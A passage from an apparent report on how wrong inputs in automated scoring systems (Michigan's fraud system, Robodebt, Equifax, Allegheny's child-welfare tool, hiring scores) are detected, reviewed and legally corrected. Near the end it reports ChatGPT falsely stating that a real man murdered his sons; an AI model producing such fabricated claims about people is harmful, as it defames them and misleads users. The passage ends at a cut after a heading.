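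Claimants and their lawyers sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated findings later that year. It then reviewed its decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. It concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were false. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap between their error rates does not measure how much the staff helped.

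These rates are much better evidence than the success rate of appeals would have been, because the agency also reviewed uncontested cases. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

Because 85% of the automated findings were wrong, the agency could have discovered the problem with a very small sample. If it had properly investigated just three randomly chosen findings, the chance of all three being correct would have been 0.15³, or about 0.3%.

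### Rules that compare one field with another

A *logic rule* flags combinations of data that cannot all be true. In a lawsuit against TransUnion, the law firm Berger Montague quotes an example from a 2022 CFPB opinion in which one account marks the borrower as deceased while every other account shows continuing payments. Each entry looks normal alone, so the conflict is visible only when they are compared. The law firm Hudson Cook (2026) reports that the CFPB has withdrawn most of its guidance since early 2025, but the credit bureaus still have a statutory duty of accuracy.

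The CFPB's order requires Equifax to write such rules for furnishers' replies to disputes, submit them to the agency and review them every year. When a reply breaks a rule, Equifax must try to resolve the conflict before finishing the investigation.

Similar rules can cover calculated inputs. For example, the age of a person's oldest account should rise by one month every month unless an account leaves the file. In the example with the fixed date, that age would have dropped by several months overnight in many files. Such a rule could have stopped the Equifax fault even if no one knew the correct scores.

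Robodebt would have needed a different check, because A$1,000 a fortnight is a plausible income. The system could, for example, have compared the averaged income with any employment dates on file. If a person started work in January, the system should not assign them wages for the previous August.

### Counting disputes and errors by source

A bureau can also look for faults by grouping disputes by lender. Suppose a small lender normally gets 40 disputes a month, and a software fault adds 160. Counts of independent events usually vary by about the square root of their average, so Equifax's monthly total of about 765,000 disputes would fluctuate by roughly 875 by chance, and the extra 160 would go unnoticed. The lender's own count would normally vary by only about six, so a jump from 40 to 200 would be unmistakable.

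Grouping disputes works better when the records contain specific reasons. A code such as "payment credited to the wrong account" would point to the fault at Ana's card issuer, but "inaccurate information" would show only that something had changed. A credit repair firm's campaign can also cause a sudden jump in disputes, so the next step is to investigate a sample of them properly.

The order requires Equifax to monitor furnishers using three rates: how often their replies break the logic rules, how often people dispute the same item again, and how often the furnisher confirms its own data. A lender that confirms 95% of disputed entries may have excellent records or may never check them. A high confirmation rate is more suspicious when there are also many repeat disputes, but a few hundred random checks against independent evidence would settle the question. If a furnisher has persistent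 problems with its investigations, Equifax must use these rates to help identify data it should remove from people's files. It must also review a sample of repeat disputes every month to see whether its own process needs changing.

None of this helps unless someone has the authority and the will to stop the system. In Robodebt, the tribunal had already identified the faulty rule in its rulings.

### Watching the scores

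An alarm can compare today's scores with those from an earlier period. A common measure in credit scoring is the *population stability index*, which divides scores into bands and adds up the differences between the two periods:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the share of people in band *i* in the earlier period and *aᵢ* is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a result below 0.1 means that nothing important has changed.

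This measure can miss a fault that harms many people. Suppose five bands each hold 20% of applicants, and a fault moves 1% of all applicants from each of the top four bands into the one below. The top band now holds 19% and the bottom band 21%, while the three in between still hold 20% because they gain as many people as they lose. The index is about 0.001, one-hundredth of the usual threshold, although 4% of applicants are in too low a band. If some scores rise while others fall, as happened at Equifax, the change is even harder to see.

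A stricter threshold would catch smaller faults but would also react to ordinary changes, such as a car dealers' sale that brings in younger borrowers. Watching the inputs as well is usually better. If 40% of applicants normally have an inquiry from the past month and a stuck date cuts that to 10%, the fall of 30 percentage points would be obvious even in a group of 1,000 applications, where chance normally moves the share by only about 1.5 points. On a busy server, this check could detect the fault on the first day.

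### Replaying known cases

The most direct protection against a bad software change is to run the same files through the old and new versions and compare the scores. If the change should not affect scores, any difference is a reason to stop. Equifax made much the same comparison after the fault, when it simulated corrected scores to find out which people the fault had affected.

A very small test before the release would probably have revealed the fault. If the fault altered 12% of scores, a test of 36 randomly chosen files would have had about a 99% chance of showing at least one difference (1 − 0.88³⁶). Rarer faults need larger tests, but computers can easily run thousands of files.

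The test has to use realistic dates, however. Programmers often set a constant date in test software so that a file produces the same answer every time. If the old version used that date too, the two versions would agree, and the fault would appear only when live customers were scored on a different date. This is a realistic possibility because the CFPB described the faulty code as "test code" in a live system, though the published findings do not say how it got there. A good precaution is to keep a few artificial files on the live server, score them every day, and check the answers against values worked out separately.

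Pennsylvania's settlement requires Equifax to review changes that it could reasonably expect to harm people's scores, and to train developers to keep test and live systems apart. That review could miss the most dangerous change, which may be one that nobody expects to affect scores. The CFPB's order goes further by requiring Equifax to monitor the results of any change to its systems.

The department could have tested Robodebt by taking people whose fortnightly pay it had already verified, calculating their debts by averaging, and counting how often the results differed from debts based on their actual fortnightly pay. A scheme like this needs such a check against accurate records. Comparing software versions would not help, because the program did what its designers intended.

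### Removing a weak class of data

When a fault affects a whole category of records, a company can remove the category instead of correcting entries one at a time. The three bureaus did this with most court judgments and tax liens. In 2015 they reached settlements with New York and with 31 other states. The Iowa Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance/Assurance of Voluntary Discontinuance* contains the terms. The bureaus then adopted a stricter standard for these records, effective July 2017. Each record had to include a name, an address, and either a Social Security number or a date of birth, and the bureaus had to check the court or other source for updates at least every 90 days.

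Almost no civil judgments met the standard, partly because courts leave Social Security numbers out of public documents to protect privacy. The bureaus removed nearly all judgments and about half of tax liens in July 2017, and the remaining liens by April 2018. Bankruptcies stayed on credit reports because their records usually contain enough identifying detail.

Disputes had been a poor way to fix this problem because the bureaus' vendor had not checked whether a judgment was in the right person's file. Removing the category corrected the files even of people who had never noticed the error, and nobody had to decide which person with that name the court had meant.

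Removing judgments in bulk also deletes accurate records. If 8% of judgments are attached to the wrong person or out of date (an invented figure), removing 1,000 of them deletes 80 faulty records and 920 accurate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the 920 add to what lenders already know. FICO's analysis suggested that judgments added little, since its scores predicted default about as well without them. This is probably because people with a court judgment against them often have missed payments on file too. FICO estimated that about 6% of people with scores would have a record removed from their file, and that most of them would gain fewer than 20 points.

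Specialist companies still sell records of judgments and liens to lenders, though, and tenant-screening firms still collect eviction cases from the courts. Someone wrongly listed as having another person's judgment may now pass a credit check but still be unable to rent a flat.

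## Whether human reviewers notice wrong inputs

Suppose Ana Morales's car lender has an employee look at every application before refusing it. The employee sees a score below the cutoff and a late payment in March. A false late payment looks like a true one, and the employee has no bank statement to compare it with, so the lender still refuses her application.

In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings in which staff played some part were wrong. But people who see a score before acting on it do sometimes make up for wrong inputs. The best evidence of this comes from a child abuse and neglect hotline.

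### Noticing an error and disagreeing with a score

The number of scores a reviewer overrides does not show how often she noticed a wrong input. She may reject a score because an input is wrong, for example because the file lists three earlier investigations of a family that had none. She may also accept every input and still think the score is wrong, perhaps because she knows something the model does not use.

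Reviewers' ability to notice wrong inputs is measured by how much more often they override wrong scores than right ones. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 scores, of which 100 are based on wrong inputs. The first overrides 20% of scores regardless of whether they are right, which removes 20 wrong scores and 180 right ones. The second overrides 60% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones, which removes 60 wrong scores and 45 right ones. The first reviewer overrides more scores in total, 200 against 105, but is no more likely to override a wrong score than a right one. Calculating this difference requires knowing which scores were wrong, which is rare outside a laboratory.

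Researchers call the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it *automation bias*. It can lead a reviewer to act on a false alarm or to do nothing because no alarm appeared.

### The fault in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a scoring tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how the workers used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. When someone reports a concern about a child, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. The tool searches public records on everyone in the case, including earlier child-welfare reports, criminal cases and use of public benefits. One model estimates each child's chance of being removed from home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The tool converts both estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and shows the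 worker the highest one. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as "mandatory", but the worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned 0, so a mother with three earlier reports could enter the model as if she had none. To find out what workers should have seen, the researchers used scores recalculated later from corrected inputs. These are the scores the model should have produced, but they can still be wrong about a family. A few recalculated scores also differed from the originals because the records had changed, for example when investigators identified a different person as the perpetrator.

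In a later paper under the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova give counts for 10,946 cases in which workers had a choice.

| Displayed score, compared with the recalculated one | Cases | Flag wrongly missing | Flag wrongly shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 (53%) | 1,682 | 1 |
| The same | 2,458 (22%) | 223 | 7 |
| Too high | 2,652 (24%) | 53 | 33 |

Fewer than a quarter of the displayed scores were right, though many of the errors were small. The tool hid far more warnings than it invented. Of the 2,849 cases that should have carried a flag, 1,958 had none, while only 41 had a flag they should not have had. (A flag could be wrong beside a correct number because it depended on the removal score alone.)

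### How the workers responded

Workers relied on more than the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have carried a flag whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The social workers who then visited the families mostly agreed. In the same score range, more than half of the investigated cases with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

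The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of wrong flags, compared with about 34% of all flags, and only that nine-point difference suggests that they could tell which flags were wrong. If the number of wrong flags was close to the 41 in the later count, the range of sampling error around the 57% would be 42% to 72%.

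The later paper used regression to compare cases with the same recalculated score, controlling for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. Cases whose displayed score was too low had about 70% higher odds of investigation than cases whose score was displayed correctly. Even workers who ignored the tool completely should have treated the two groups alike, so the likely explanation is that the fault did not affect families at random. Replacing a count with 0 changes nothing for a family whose count is already 0, so the affected families were those with a history. They were also more likely to need services once investigated, and may have been at higher risk than even the correct score implied. The comparison therefore shows that workers used other information, but it cannot measure how much of the error they corrected.

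The reanalysis is less reassuring than the first paper about the 41 wrong flags. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these cases than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations were less likely to lead to anything. Because there are so few cases, Fogliato and his co-authors treat this as only a hint of automation bias. The two results are compatible, since workers can follow wrong flags less often than right ones but still too often.

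In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found a similar imbalance in 14,475 cases from December 2016 to July 2018. Among cases with the same displayed score and similar characteristics, the investigation rate was about 12 percentage points higher when the score was too low, but only about 4 points lower when it was too high. They suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly. Errors that raise a score may also be harder to see. A long family history clearly conflicts with a score of 3, but a worker who finds nothing alarming behind a score of 18 can't rule out that the tool used a record she hasn't opened.

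De-Arteaga and her co-authors wondered whether the workers coped with wrong scores because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this and found no evidence for it. In cases without a flag, a score that was too low raised the investigation rate by about 14 percentage points among senior workers, 15 among those hired after the tool arrived and 14 among temporary staff. The newer permanent staff, however, followed the displayed score slightly more closely in general.

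### Compensating without knowing of the fault

The workers had two sources that the fault did not affect. They heard the caller's account, and they could look up the family's history in the county's database, which was still correct because the error arose when the tool fetched its inputs. The score also appeared only after a worker had entered the details of the call, by which time she had probably formed a view.

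This kind of input error was among the easiest for a human reviewer to notice. If the database had listed another woman's criminal record under the mother's name, a worker who checked it would have found the same false record that the tool had used, much as Ana's card issuer finds a missed payment in its own ledger. Only the caller's account would have contradicted the score.

The workers also did not know that anything was broken. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's launch. A worker could investigate a family despite a score of 6 because the call sounded serious, without suspecting that the tool had counted three earlier reports as none. Her decision would be right, but the fault would remain and produce a wrong score for the next family.

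She also could not have seen the zeros, because the tool displayed only the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led workers to trust the list and stop opening the original records.

### When an explanation gets in the way

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them catch its mistakes. In four experiments, about 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some also saw the model's formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction.

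The test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it did not account for how unusual that combination is. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, found the same result. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

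Two changes removed the difference. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned of the model, and those who then saw the formula did no worse than the rest. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the formula no longer made those estimates worse.

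These experiments are indirect evidence about wrong inputs, because the apartment's details were correct and the model was at fault. But noticing a wrong input takes much the same skill, so a reviewer who overlooks three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment will also overlook them when they are a typing error. The participants were laypeople who earned $1 to $2.50 and had nothing at stake. For a less extreme apartment, with two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no clear difference to how far people departed from the model's prediction. The results are a reason to be careful about surrounding the inputs with coefficients. They don't count against showing reviewers the inputs themselves, since all groups saw the apartment's details.

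### Extreme scores and middling ones

Researchers rarely have a record of what officials say to one another about a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Teams chosen at random had access to a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of removal from home within two years. They were supposed to look at it only after discussing the case and reaching a first view.

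Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless because the team had to decide whether to investigate. Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view, and teams usually explained away one that didn't, reasoning that the tool gave too much weight to old events or lacked information about a recent divorce. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, a high score (16 in one, 20 in the other) led the team to look into a report it had meant to drop. Overall, scores were not significantly associated with decisions.

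The study did not involve any known faulty scores, but the pattern suggests how a team would respond to them. If missing records cut a child's score from 19 to 11, the team would probably not react to the 11, and nobody would notice that a warning was missing. If they cut it to 2 and the team already leaned towards dropping the case, the score would lead the team to drop it. The team would at least discuss a score wrongly raised to 19. That score might then lead to a needless investigation, or the team might attribute it to the tool's known weaknesses and never ask whether a record was false.

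One team explained a surprisingly low score of 1 by saying "there's probably no history". That was a sensible guess if the tool was working, but in light of Allegheny's zeros, a family whose history had failed to load would look the same. The caseworkers would have had trouble telling the two apart, because some did not know which records the tool used, and discussions often wrongly assumed that it counted parents' criminal cases.

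A team's disagreement with a score would not have proved that an input was wrong. Even at a score of 20, the predicted chance of removal was 35%, so most such children would stay at home. A team that thinks a particular child with a 20 is safe may be right even if every input is correct.

This evidence comes from the tool's early days in one county, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. But the contrast with Allegheny points to a trade-off. Forming a view first protects a team from wrong scores, but in Douglas County it also seems to have kept nearly all the correct scores from influencing decisions.

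### Checking text that AI has written

Reviewers increasingly check summaries or drafts written by language models. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of these drafts. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

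Reviewers did better in other studies. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed them, and the one who did not was the least experienced. One error reviewed by six doctors is little evidence about the effect of experience in general.

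Omissions are especially hard to notice because the reader has to think of something that is not on the page. The emergency department's AI drafts left out six items. When the same six doctors wrote the notes by hand, they left out those items 58% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were unimportant, which is plausible, but it also means that a reviewer with the same habits would often have left the omissions uncorrected.

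Whether reviewers notice errors also depends on what they can check against. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged answers that an AI had drawn from documents, using the full document, extracted passages or an explanation by a language model. Those who got the explanation relied on it too much and missed errors. They did not rate it as more trustworthy than the other aids, but they ended up with more trust in the AI that had written the answers. People with the full document were the most accurate on answers that combined several facts, though the differences were tentative. An explanation generated from the same text as the answer is a weak check, as is a lender's second look at its own ledger, because neither is independent of what is being checked.

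### What review needs in order to work

To notice a wrong input, a reviewer needs evidence that could not have been affected by the fault, and she has to look at it before the score or its explanation shapes her view. Allegheny's workers had such evidence in the caller's account. The lender's employee has none unless Ana's bank statement is in the file.

A reviewer also needs enough time. Allegheny's workers spent 25 to 35 minutes on a call, including the paperwork, and the Douglas County teams averaged 12 minutes on a report. By comparison, Experian reported to Congress that it used 21 seconds of staff time per disputed item. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort.

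However, reviewers who have enough time may still not pay attention. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers paid almost £800 for people to judge AI summaries, screened the participants and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% passed, though the check was meant to be easy to spot. Two language models also passed, so software could do some of the checking for obvious errors, but the models were less reliable on subtle ones.

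Authority to override depends partly on how much trouble an override causes the person who makes it. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, and the reanalysis found a hint of deference on the wrong flags. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". Requiring reasons only from people who disagree with the machine will discourage some justified overrides. In earlier experiments cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, which supports also requiring reasons from people who agree with the machine.

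The last requirement is feedback, which reviewers get more reliably for some errors than for others. A worker who investigates a family needlessly will learn this from the visit, but one who trusts a falsely low score and closes the case may never find out, because nobody visits. Feedback on typical cases is also not enough. Participants in the apartment experiments learned the true prices of ten ordinary apartments before the test and still made mistakes on the unusual one.

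Agencies can create the missing feedback by giving reviewers practice cases with planted errors, as the study of doctors' messages did. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 30%, give or take 13 points. Practice cases keep false records out of real children's files, but people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Feedback also has to reach whoever maintains the tool. If Allegheny's workers had been able to see and report that the tool had counted no earlier reports where the database listed three, a few such notes about different families would have pointed to the query as the source of the error.

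## Correcting inputs that are themselves predictions

Ana Morales's late payment was a recorded event, and a bank statement could show that the record was false. Many newer systems also use *inferred inputs*, which are predictions or a machine's readings of documents. Some of these inputs have no source record to check.

Suppose Ana applies for a project manager job. The employer's software reads her CV, adds what it finds about her online and scores her 2.5 out of 5. The recruiter opens only applications that score 4 or more, so nobody reads hers.

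### Four objections to one hiring score

If Ana could see everything behind the score, she might object to it in any of four ways.

| Her claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying fact is wrong | Her profile includes a job that another Ana Morales held | Employment records |
| The machine misread the document | Her CV gives a job as "2016–present", but the software recorded that it ended in 2016 | The CV |
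| The inference is unsupported | The software labels her an introvert because she seldom posts online | Data on how often the label is right for people who seldom post |
| The prediction is unfair though its inputs are true | The model marks her down for living far from the office | A judgement about what an employer may take into account |

The misreading is the easiest to fix, because anyone can compare the CV with the recorded dates in a few seconds. But Ana has to see the recorded dates, since her own copy of the CV is correct and doesn't show the error. Listing the other woman's job in Ana's record is a mixed-file error, and it may be harder to remove than one at a credit bureau if the software copied the job from a website with no dispute process.

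Some inferences are easy to test. If hiring software assumes that an applicant can't use spreadsheets because her CV doesn't mention them, she can take a test, and the result can replace the guess. If it labels her an introvert, no test is as clear, but she can still ask what the label is based on. An inference can also be well supported and still be false. If 80% of applicants who leave spreadsheets off their CVs can't use them, the guess is wrong for one in five of those applicants.

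The final score is a forecast, which is even harder to call wrong. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who score 2.5 would do well in the job. The score is then accurate for the group, even if Ana would have been one of the 30. Her better argument is that the correct dates would have put her in a different group.

None of this helps with the fourth objection. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people may live farther from work and lose more time to traffic. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do better in other respects. The lateness records could all be accurate, so to remove the disadvantage the employer would have to change what the model predicts.

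Discrimination law is the usual route for that objection. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse Workday, which makes hiring software, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 22 June 2026 the judge let claims under California's anti-discrimination law go ahead (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November the company asked the court to break up that group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026), but people who never see a score have trouble proving that they received one.

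### Whether a hiring score is a consumer report

Two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to bring hiring scores under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for more than 100 employers, including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley. Their filing, *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2026), uses the company's own publications to describe how it builds its "Match Score":

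1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's CV. It can recognise similar work under different job titles.
2. Other models calculate features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles and the resemblance to high performers who have held the job.
3. A final model blends the features into a prediction. It learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes were known. The result runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5.

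The likely future job titles are predictions used to make another prediction. If the software misread Ana's dates in the first step, the predicted titles would probably be wrong too, and correcting the dates would help only if the software then recalculated everything that depended on them. Part of her score would also depend on other people's careers, which she could not check or correct. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software also labels people's personalities with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

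Under the act, a *consumer report* can cover a person's character or personal characteristics as well as debts, if a company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information supplies it for use in hiring. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold meets this definition because it gathers data from applicants, employers and sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, evaluates the data, and sells the result to employers. Eightfold's privacy policy mentions inferences about people's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes".

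If the argument succeeds, job applicants will have stronger rights than borrowers do. An employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get their permission. Before it rejects anyone because of the report, it must send them a copy so they can dispute errors. Ana's car lender only had to tell her after its decision.

As the National Law Review points out, the applicants need to show only that Eightfold skipped the required procedures, not that the scores are biased. That makes the case easier to bring, because they know so little about their scores. The complaint identifies no false entry in Kistler's profile, which she had no chance to inspect. It alleges "upon information and belief" what Eightfold collected about her, including location data and social media profiles.

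Eightfold denies breaking the law. It argues in its motion to dismiss that it makes software which employers build into their own systems to analyse what applicants have told them (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). By this reasoning, it is no more a credit bureau than the maker of a spreadsheet program is. Polenberg (2026) objects in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* that the case stretches decades-old laws to settle a question that legislators should decide.

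If the software used only Ana's CV and scored it for one employer, Eightfold's defence would be strong. If it added facts from elsewhere, the product would look much more like a background check. The case is harder if the model scores only her CV but was trained on data about other people's careers. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that collecting data to train such a model could bring a company under the act, but the agency withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The statute did not change, so a court could still reach the same conclusion, though without the agency's support.

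The case began in a state court. Eightfold moved it to the federal court in San Francisco, as MLex reported on 2 March in *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026), and filed its motion to dismiss in April. Mills's survey of 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026), still treats the question as undecided.

A victory would most help people like Ana correct wrong facts and misreadings, which a company can check against a document. A dispute over the label "introvert" would probably fail the appeals courts' "objectively and readily verifiable" test. The act also lets a credit bureau leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file it shows people on request. Employers have a separate duty to supply a copy of the report, with no such exception, so applicants might see a score from the employer that the company that produced it could withhold.

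### European rights over data and decisions

In Europe, Ana's rights would not depend on whether Eightfold resembles a credit bureau. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, trace the difference to the 1970s. The United States seriously applied fair-information principles only to government and credit reporting, while Europe extended them to nearly all use of personal data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights now gives everyone a right to see data about themselves and have it corrected.

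Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018, requires an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay. The person can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement. Article 19 requires the organisation to pass the correction on to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An American credit bureau has to pass a correction on only to recipients whom the person names.

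Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision. Hoofnagle and colleagues read the regulation as clearly favouring human involvement in decisions.

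On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case arose after a lender refused someone a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and it withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that nobody would then be answerable, since the bureau would not count as the decision-maker and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

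The same reasoning would probably cover the company behind Ana's hiring score, because a recruiter who never opens applications below 4 relies entirely on the score. The result is less certain if the recruiter reads every application and uses the score as one factor, since the court did not say how much reliance counts as "strong".

The next ruling concerned what people can learn about such a score. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, because few people could use it. The court suggested explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that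 claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

An explanation of that kind would help Ana. If she learned that she would have scored 4 with her current job recorded as continuing, she would know at once that the software had misread her dates. She could not learn this from being told that "experience" has a weight of 0.3.

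Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. People can use it when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including hiring tools, has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful. For a hiring decision, the employer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human makes the final decision, but it does not include a right to correct anything.

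The original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. An applicant might therefore argue that the right to an explanation already exists, and an employer might answer that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The employer's argument seems stronger, so an applicant who wants an explanation before the end of 2027 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

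### Whether an inference can be inaccurate

The right to rectification covers "inaccurate" data, but the GDPR does not define the word. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are personal data about the candidate, so an opinion can fall within data protection law. European regulators' guidelines on profiling go further and apply the right to scores and profiles as well as to the facts used to produce them. A practical argument for including scores is that a recruiter acts on the score and may never look at the CV, so a right that covered only the CV would leave out the data that harmed the candidate.

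The same ruling also supports the opposite view. The court said that a candidate cannot use the right of rectification to correct wrong answers after an exam, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew that day, and wrong answers show that accurately. The record would be inaccurate if, for example, two candidates' scripts had been mixed up. An earlier ruling, *YS* (2014), held that the legal analysis in an immigration file is not itself personal data, partly because people would otherwise use data protection law to challenge the decision.

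In a medical example from the regulators' guidelines, a computer system places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease, and the patient never develops it. The profile stated only a higher probability, so it was not necessarily inaccurate. The patient may still add a statement, perhaps with the result of a more advanced system.

Each side is right about a different kind of inference. A guess about a present fact, such as whether Ana can use spreadsheets, is inaccurate if it doesn't match the fact. A probability is inaccurate if the software calculated it from a misread date, but a correctly calculated probability doesn't become inaccurate because something unlikely happened.

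That leaves labels like "introvert", which may not be definitely true or false. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed in 2019 that companies should have to justify such inferences by explaining why the data are relevant to the conclusion and showing that the method is statistically reliable. The company would then have to show that infrequent posting is evidence about personality, and Ana would not have to prove that she is outgoing. This would answer the third objection better than rectification does, but European law has no general right to this kind of justification.

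### False facts inside a language model

A general-purpose language model can produce a false statement about Ana that no document ever contained. Training adjusts billions of numbers so that the model generates likely text, and the model does not keep a file on her with a field for her date of birth.

The Austrian privacy group noyb first took this problem to regulators in April 2024, with a complaint that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

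In March 2025, noyb filed a second, more serious complaint in Norway. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. The crime was invented, but his home town and the number and sex of his children were correct. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. The group argued that the false material might still be in the model, where Holmen could not check for it.

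Each remedy has a weakness. Blocking a name hides true statements along with the false one. If the model searches the web, correcting the document it relies on will often correct the answer, but the model may also answer without searching. Retraining is expensive and may not help if no particular document caused the mistake.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it does not, and that people's rights therefore apply to its inputs and outputs. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said this depends on the model and how easily someone could extract personal data from it.

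In a hiring decision, the model's output matters more than this dispute might suggest. If a recruiter's software asks a language model about Ana and saves a false answer in her file, that answer is an ordinary record that the employer can delete. Being unable to edit the model doesn't justify keeping the false answer. But if the software asks again when Ana next applies, the model may repeat it, just as a deleted debt can return to a credit report when a furnisher reports it again.

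### Colorado and California

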